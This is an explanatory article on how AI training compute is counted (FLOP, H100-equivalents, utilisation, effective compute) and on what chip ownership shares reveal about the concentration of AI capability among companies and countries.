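# Effective Compute and Raw FLOP as Measures of Concentrated AI Capability

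## How AI compute is counted and why its distribution is watched

Compute, or computing power, is the capacity of computer chips to carry out the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. It is one of three technical inputs to AI systems, along with data and algorithms, and the easiest for outsiders to see and count. A small number of companies own most of it. Researchers and governments therefore often treat a company's or country's share of the world's AI chips as a sign of how much AI capability it holds, and of how concentrated that capability has become. However, two holders with the same hardware may differ in capability, because one may keep its chips busier or get more out of each calculation.

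### Operations, chips and training runs

The basic unit of AI compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A count of FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI give a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick. At that speed, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

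Developers wire such chips into clusters that work on a single task as if they were one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) described clusters of tens of thousands of chips that drew dozens of megawatts. Such clusters have since grown more than tenfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital costs of $35 billion.

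A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training then uses reinforcement learning and other methods to build particular skills and behaviour. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

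All three stages draw on the same supply of chips, so a large stock of chips does not necessarily mean large training runs. Most AI compute already went to inference when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They cite Google's estimate that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and an Amazon estimate of 90% for its own cloud.

### Estimating the size of a training run

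AI companies often keep the compute behind a model to themselves, but outsiders can estimate it from two numbers that leak out more readily:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

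The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. One H100 running at its rated speed would need about 880 days for this training, and a thousand would need less than one day. Real runs take longer because no chip sustains its rated speed. The model is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 6,000 times as much.

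The formula is an approximation for large, dense models, in which every parameter acts on every token. It leaves out computation that grows with the length of the input, and not all researchers count N the same way. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" study included them. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30% in developers' estimates. It also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

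Deciding what compute to count is harder than doing the multiplication. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out exploratory research that led to a more efficient training technique, and the training of a stronger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the new one. Two models can therefore have the same official figure even though one developer used many times more compute to learn how to train its model, so comparing developers by training compute can be misleading.

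### What more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their pretraining loss, the error in predicting text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. A textbook form of the relation, as given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found α to be about 0.05, over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

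The exponent is small, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only a little over 3%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Returns to compute are dependable but diminish steeply, and the percentage gap between two developers' losses depends on the ratio of their compute, not the absolute difference. If one holder has 40% of the world's compute and another has 4%, and each puts the same fraction of its share into one training run with the same method, the curve predicts a loss about 11% lower for the first.

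How much the 11% matters depends on what the models can do at each level, and loss is a poor guide to that. Performance on a task can stay flat and then jump. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that nearly solves a problem, while others reply that in practice only solved problems count. Sastry and colleagues still judge compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, though they call it "only a high-level proxy" for capability.

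A further limit, which matters more for comparing holders, is that researchers fit the curve to one architecture and one training method at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem. The curve predicts what a developer would gain from ten times more compute if it changed nothing else, but not which of two developers using different methods and data will build the more capable model.

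Developers have nevertheless spent heavily in the expectation that this relation will hold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth, since the computing power a dollar buys has doubled only about every two years. The rest comes from higher spending on ever larger clusters, which few organisations can afford.

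### Why observers of concentrated power look at chips

A good training method fits in a paper and a trained model fits on a disk, so both can cross a border in seconds. Sastry and colleagues cite the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent also matters, but nobody has a good way to count it. Chips are easier to count and control because they are physical objects with published specifications, kept in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies, and whoever has them can shut others out. Their supply chain is also concentrated, with one company, ASML, making all of the most advanced lithography machines. Because of these properties, Sastry and colleagues propose that governments use public information about compute to estimate which companies and countries could build the most capable systems, though they concede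 that the method is coarse.

The distribution of compute is also watched because of its cost. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute enables better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Firms that can finance projects internally, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, start with an advantage. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that whoever controls the compute also decides what gets built and evaluated, which leaves academics and smaller firms dependent on those decisions.

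Ownership of AI compute is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Compute share and the concentration index

A holder's compute share is its physical compute divided by the total physical compute of all holders. This share depends on who counts as the holder. OpenAI rents almost all of its chips, so it barely appears in a table of owners, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

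To turn a set of shares into one number, economists commonly use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI): square each holder's percentage share and add up the squares. A single holder with everything scores 10,000, and a crowd of tiny holders scores close to zero. A short official explainer, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

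30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.8.

Suppose now that the four firms are holders of AI chips, and that differences in method change what each operation is worth.

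| Case | Shares after adjustment (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All four equally efficient | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2,600 |
| The two smaller holders get twice as much from each operation | 21, 21, 29, 29 | 2,551 |
| One of the larger holders gets twice as much from each operation | 46, 23, 15, 15 | 3,136 |

In the middle case, the index hardly moves even though the leaders and followers have swapped places, because it measures how unequal the shares are, not who holds them. In the last case, the same hardware gives a much more concentrated result. A count of chips would be the same in all three cases.

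Published indices for AI also vary with what is counted. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores cloud infrastructure at a moderate 1,410, using revenue as a stand-in for installed chips, and the most advanced lithography at about 10,000. For developers of frontier models, the 2025 score was only about 490 by company. By country, the Chinese and American shares alone give a score of about 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample and American ones released 68. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the index to business ties between companies, without regard to their size, and gets 0.054 for compute and hardware on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the usual scale. This is the study's highest score for any part of the supply chain, but it cannot be compared with a score based on chips or revenue.

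A high score does not prove market power either. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers.

### The argument from compute share

Set out in full, the reasoning from chips to power has four premises:

1. All holders can use their installed chips in similar proportion.
2. More training compute yields more capability.
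3. Holders are about equally efficient at turning compute into capability, or become so quickly.
4. A lead in capability brings power.

If all four hold, a holder's share of installed chips is a fair guide to its share of AI capability and to the power that comes with it.

Premise 1 doesn't require chips to run at their full rated speed. If every holder wasted 60% of that speed, their shares would stay the same. Likewise, under premise 3, a more efficient method that everyone has changes nobody's share. Shares become misleading when these factors differ between holders, especially when they vary with the holder's size. Compute share understates concentration if the largest holders also have the best methods, and overstates it if scarcity pushes smaller holders into methods that need less compute. Analysts call compute adjusted for such differences in efficiency "effective compute".

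The literature has often assumed premise 3. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts with a model in which all actors have equal access to efficiency improvements, and only later considers that large investors may keep their own advances private. An Epoch AI newsletter describes an earlier estimate of the pace of progress, by the same writer, that treated every laboratory as having equally good algorithms and data, and it calls that assumption "clearly false". This refutes the claim that holders are equally efficient at any given moment, but leaves open whether the laggards catch up fast enough for the differences not to matter.

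The scaling curve supports premise 2, at least for a fixed method. Premise 4 is more often an assumption than a finding. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, builds it into its definition of power centralisation, which singles out groups "with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems". The following sections test premises 1 (usable chips) and 3 (efficiency), and discuss premises 2 and 4 only where necessary for those tests.

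## From installed chips to usable training compute

A holder can put only part of its chips' rated speed into training. What is left after the losses is its usable training compute, the number of operations it can devote to training in a given period:

U = N × R × f × a × u × t

N is the number of chips and R is their rated speed, so N × R is the holder's installed compute. Of that compute, f is the fraction in operation, and a is the fraction of operating compute used for training. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of rated speed that a training run achieves, and t is the length of the period. Losses common to all holders do not change their shares, so premise 1 depends on how much f, a and u differ between holders, and on whether R is the right measure of a chip.

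### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates the numbers for five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimates combine reported revenue, prices, analysts' figures and press reports, and the upper end of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, because Nvidia reports its compute revenue and has disclosed some shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. *AI Chip Owners*, also from Epoch AI, divides the chips among companies using vendors' disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought what. It counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them.

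To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak speed, in operations per second, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving their length usually doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The H100 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (the European Commission's figure) and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds because it understands that 8-bit numbers are now widely used for inference and for training at major laboratories. It uses the 16-bit speed for chips without an 8-bit mode. A chip that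 matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100, even if its owner would use only 16-bit numbers.

The newest chips also have a 4-bit mode, which makes the conversion to H100 equivalents less certain. Nvidia's B300, from its Blackwell generation, has a peak of 13,500 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits. One convention multiplies operations by bit length to make formats comparable, which makes a B300 equivalent to about 3.4 H100s. In Epoch AI's model of Anthropic's chips, which uses 8-bit speeds, every Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.53 H100s. The first method therefore gives a total about a third higher for a fleet of B300s.

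### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned roughly 5 million of them, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. But Google rents out much of this capacity and uses another part for search and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips and rent them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

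| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of all the chips sold. Google has a large lead in chip ownership, but the intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say which lab had more compute.

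Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate chip counts from electric power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Including its share of the power for servers and other equipment, an H100 uses about 1,450 watts, and a GB200, a Blackwell chip equal to 2.53 H100e, uses about 2,090. One megawatt can therefore run 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s. Epoch AI infers OpenAI's mix of chips from what Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

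The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference. Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo and widens the interval around its estimate because a competitor wrote the memo.

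Such estimates also go out of date quickly. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, or roughly half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with about $6.8 billion for cloud compute in all of 2025.

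Estimates by country differ more because analysts count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to 8% or 9%. A newer estimate uses customs records to track where chips have ended up since 2022, and puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China.

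Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11% when measured in electric power, twice its share in H100e. Less efficient chips would produce such a gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. This is half of what Epoch AI assumes for a typical mix of Nvidia chips. Ranking countries by data-centre power will therefore overstate China's computing capacity.

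Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of all chips sold to date can grow at a different rate. In 2025 that total tripled, while the amount of new compute added per year grew 2.7-fold.

### What a training run gets out of a chip

A chip reaches its peak speed only while its arithmetic units have data to process. During training, they often sit idle, waiting for data from the chip's memory or results from other chips. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI points out that communication among so many takes a larger share of the time, which lowers the fraction of peak speed the run achieves.

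A utilisation figure is hard to interpret without its number format. A run that sustains 400 trillion FLOP/s on each H100 has a utilisation of 40% measured against the chip's 16-bit speed, but 20% against its 8-bit speed. Two developers with equally good engineering could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two, so anyone who multiplies H100e by a utilisation rate has to make sure that both refer to the same format.

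Networks cause much of the waiting. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in the rack but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside it. Developers therefore use software to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a rack, so utilisation depends partly on their engineers' skill, which chip counts don't measure.

Links between distant sites are usually slower than links within a site, so chips spread across many places are less useful for one very large training run than the same chips in one place. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, about 40% of the company's total. Splitting chips across sites matters much less for inference and small experiments, which need only a fraction of one site.

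Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, so outsiders have only a partial view of how each holder's chips are distributed.

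### Why inference ranks chips differently

Inference has two stages. The model first processes the user's prompt, many tokens at a time, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again at each step. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits this second stage, and faster arithmetic would not help much.

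H100-equivalents don't measure memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But the H200 reads memory at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35, and GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites an Nvidia document reporting that the H200 runs one language model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

Which of two chips ranks higher sometimes depends on whether they are compared by rated speed or by memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs only about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, 1.2 times the H100's.

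The gap between rated and measured performance can be far larger for whole systems. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports tests in which Nvidia's Blackwell racks were, in the best case, 100 times better than a strong H100 baseline, although a GB200 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed. The newer racks had the benefit of 4-bit numbers. Software also contributes a great deal. On a Blackwell system, a technique that lets a model propose several tokens and check them in a single pass cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11, with no change to the chips.

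In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Both rates are for the stock of chips, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. The faster growth in agent capacity suggests that newer chips have improved more at running agents than their rated speeds show. If so, a holder whose chips are newer than its rivals' has a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100e.

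This affects training too. In reinforcement learning, the model must make many attempts at each task before the developer can score them and adjust the parameters. Producing those attempts is inference, so memory and networks partly determine what a holder can do in post-training.

### Chips that are not yet running

Sales figures include chips that are not yet running in data centres. Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The finished servers must then reach a data centre, where installation takes weeks or months. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to paid use, and by late 2025 it said it needed only weeks.

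When the stock of chips triples in a year, even a short delay between sale and operation greatly reduces the number in use. Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if the average lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. The lag has less effect on each holder's share. With a lag of one quarter, Google's count falls from 5 million H100e to about 4 million, still a quarter of the total. The fastest-growing holders see the largest proportional drop because recent purchases make up more of their chips.

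Even in a finished data centre, some chips sit idle because they are spares or have broken down. The public estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic avoid some of these problems because they start from working power capacity or cloud bills instead of sales, but they still don't show how many of the powered chips are in use.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips

Export controls keep the best American chips out of China, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute there, at least by rated speed. Any estimate of China's position therefore depends partly on how closely a Huawei H100-equivalent matches an Nvidia one in practice. The table compares each company's leading 2026 chip and includes Epoch AI's assumed prices.

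| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 13,500 | 2,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 4 |
| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 |
| Speed per dollar (trillion FLOP/s) | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes per second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Nvidia's chip computes almost seven times as fast as Huawei's but has only twice the memory bandwidth, and the two cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s (H100e), and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, or 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's expected output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

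Many of those Huawei chips depend on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. If one counts only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200-fold in rated speed and 71-fold in memory bandwidth. The choice of unit changes the ratio almost threefold, but Nvidia is far ahead in any plausible unit.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips with large systems. It plans to ship a machine in late 2026 that joins 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because any two chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed, while Huawei's traffic passes through several layers of shared links that may become congested. Huawei's design suits models that divide their work among many small "expert" networks, whose chips exchange many small messages. Huawei does not publish the network measurements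 that would show how well the machine handles other work.

Software is also a handicap, especially for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the programming tools for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That was one failure with one generation of chips, and more recent reports are more favorable. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be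 used to train them.

Epoch AI thinks this experience could lead to better software, which would attract more laboratories and so produce more experience. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, so they have good reason to work closely with Huawei to fix its software. For now, they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. China's share of usable training compute is therefore probably smaller than its share of H100e, though the gap should shrink if Huawei's software improves. A firm estimate of the gap would require utilisation measurements from large training runs on Ascend chips. For inference, H100-equivalents may instead understate Huawei's capacity, because they don't account for its chips' relatively good memory bandwidth.

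### Serving users, research and final training runs

The largest differences between holders may come from how they use their chips. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between inference and R&D in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. R&D includes experiments and the final training runs that produce released models, and in 2024 most R&D compute went to experiments. If that also held in 2025, final training runs received less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, or under 440,000 of its 1.74 million H100e. Experiments can lead to better training methods, but they do not make any one model's training run larger.

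Anthropic appears to have favoured R&D more strongly. According to Epoch AI, most of the company's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an anonymous summary of an interview, reports that finance chief Krishna Rao said the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development even when this makes it harder to serve customers. Google divides its chips among more uses. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems.

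Such choices can give two holders with the same number of operating chips very different amounts of usable training compute. In a hypothetical case, each operates 100,000 H100e. The first trains on 30% of its chips at 40% utilisation, and the second on 15% at 25%, with both utilisation rates measured against the 8-bit speed.

| | First holder | Second holder |
|---|---|---|
| H100e in operation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
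| H100e used for training | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Equivalent number of H100s at full speed | 12,000 | 3,750 |
| Usable training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months | 26 months |

The first holder has 3.2 times as much usable training compute, although the two would look equal in a table of installed chips. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. The second holder is nearly excluded from training at this scale, since few developers would wait more than two years for one model.

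Of the 3.2-fold gap, a factor of 2 comes from allocation and a factor of 1.6 from utilisation. The second holder could close the allocation part fairly quickly by serving fewer customers and training more. Raising utilisation is harder because it takes better software, better networks or different chips. Installed compute is thus a better guide to what a holder could do in an emergency or a race than to what it is doing now.

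Outsiders could replace some of this guesswork with data if developers published regular accounts of their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (November 2026) proposed such a system, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. They aim to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, which requires a way to check that a company has moved it.

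Under the proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time window, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how much compute was idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, and a third party would audit them. In a mock disclosure with invented numbers, 64% of compute goes to research and training that advance capabilities, 19% goes to customers and 7% is idle. The rest goes to safety-related work and to customer use that feeds back into training.

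Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough for companies with a strong incentive to cheat. A company could run jobs on outside compute that it doesn't report, or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even for these companies.

An error of that size would be small compared with the uncertainty in present estimates. For OpenAI's total alone, the high end of the range is almost twice the low end. But the proposed categories group experiments with final training runs, so the size of the final runs would remain unknown. The logs would also record chip-hours rather than completed operations, so two developers could report identical hours on identical chips and still differ in utilisation by as much as the two holders in the example.

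## What effective compute means

A better network design, cleaner data or a better balance between parameters and training tokens lets a model perform better with the same number of operations. Effective compute expresses such gains as extra operations. Researchers calculate it by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to perform equally well.

### The compute-equivalent gain

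In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute at which the old method would match the new model's performance.

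Suppose a new method reaches a certain score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP for the same score:

gain = 10²⁵ / (2.5 × 10²⁴) = 4

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this gain, in this case 4 × 2.5 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model that has already been tested, the multiplication reverses the division used to calculate the gain, so the result is the old method's compute. The gain is more useful for untested runs. If the developer next spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a run with the new method, the run's effective compute will be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the gain is still 4 at that size.

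One can also measure the gain by how much less compute the new method needs to match the old model. Davidson and colleagues accept this definition as equally valid, but the two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose the new method needs 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The gain is then 2 by this definition and 4 by the first. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoid the ambiguity by treating the gain as a function f(C), where the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with C / f(C). In the example, f is 2 at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵, so a single multiplier gives the gain at only one amount of compute.

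Both methods should also use compute efficiently, or the comparison will be biased toward one of them. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 9 from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They compared small and large versions of Google's PaLM model, but the large version had been trained on too little text for its size, so the comparison understated the benefit of extra compute. Data from another family of models gave much lower estimates.

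### The AlexNet study

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) put the idea in this form. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. A network matched AlexNet when its five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data it took to reach that target.

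Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached the same accuracy with 44 times less, which means the required compute had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the data, with half as many operations in each. The measured gain depends on how long AlexNet was trained, though. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold.

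Hernandez and Brown then estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute used in the largest training runs by a 25-fold improvement in efficiency. OpenAI, where both worked, compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

The estimate of 7.5 million is less certain than the measured 25-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining 2012 methods scaled up to 2018 capabilities, but they measured the saving at the 2012 level of capability. They call this part of their work speculative and think 25 is probably too low. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) also finds that a target as easy as AlexNet's tends to understate progress. But the estimate could also be too high. *GATE* (2025), an economic model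 of AI automation, warns that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible, and a single effective-compute figure doesn't show this difference.

### Speed, cost and capability

Some improvements let chips finish a training run sooner without changing the FLOP count. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, which saves time and energy. Its benefit belongs in utilisation, and an analyst who also credited it to training efficiency would count it twice. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from better use of chips and from doing the same calculation at lower precision.

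The cost of reaching a given result can fall much faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. The best later network in the study matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier than AlexNet, with 10 times fewer operations. But in DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training to that level fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilisation. Pilz and colleagues treat compute per dollar separately from algorithmic efficiency.

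Effective compute is also an input to capability, and the two need not rise in proportion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes the relation as

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, A is the efficiency multiplier and C is training compute. The paper assumes almost nothing about the function F. Twice the effective compute might therefore lengthen the tasks by a few minutes or by days. A holder with two thirds of the world's effective compute does not have two thirds of its AI capability, whatever that would mean.

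### Reference method, measure and scale

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls effective compute a relative metric and gives the example of a model with four times the effective compute "relative to GPT-4 test loss". Many uses of the term are less precise. Thomas Larsen complained that AI companies had written it into their safety policies without specifying the baseline techniques or the scale, and that OpenAI had not defined it.

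The same series of models can show rapid progress or none, depending on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use the Transformer, the dominant design for language models since 2017, with an added "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. Their gain grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older design, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

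The choice of performance measure matters just as much. Minerva is a version of PaLM with further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain from that training as follows:

| Test | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 5 |

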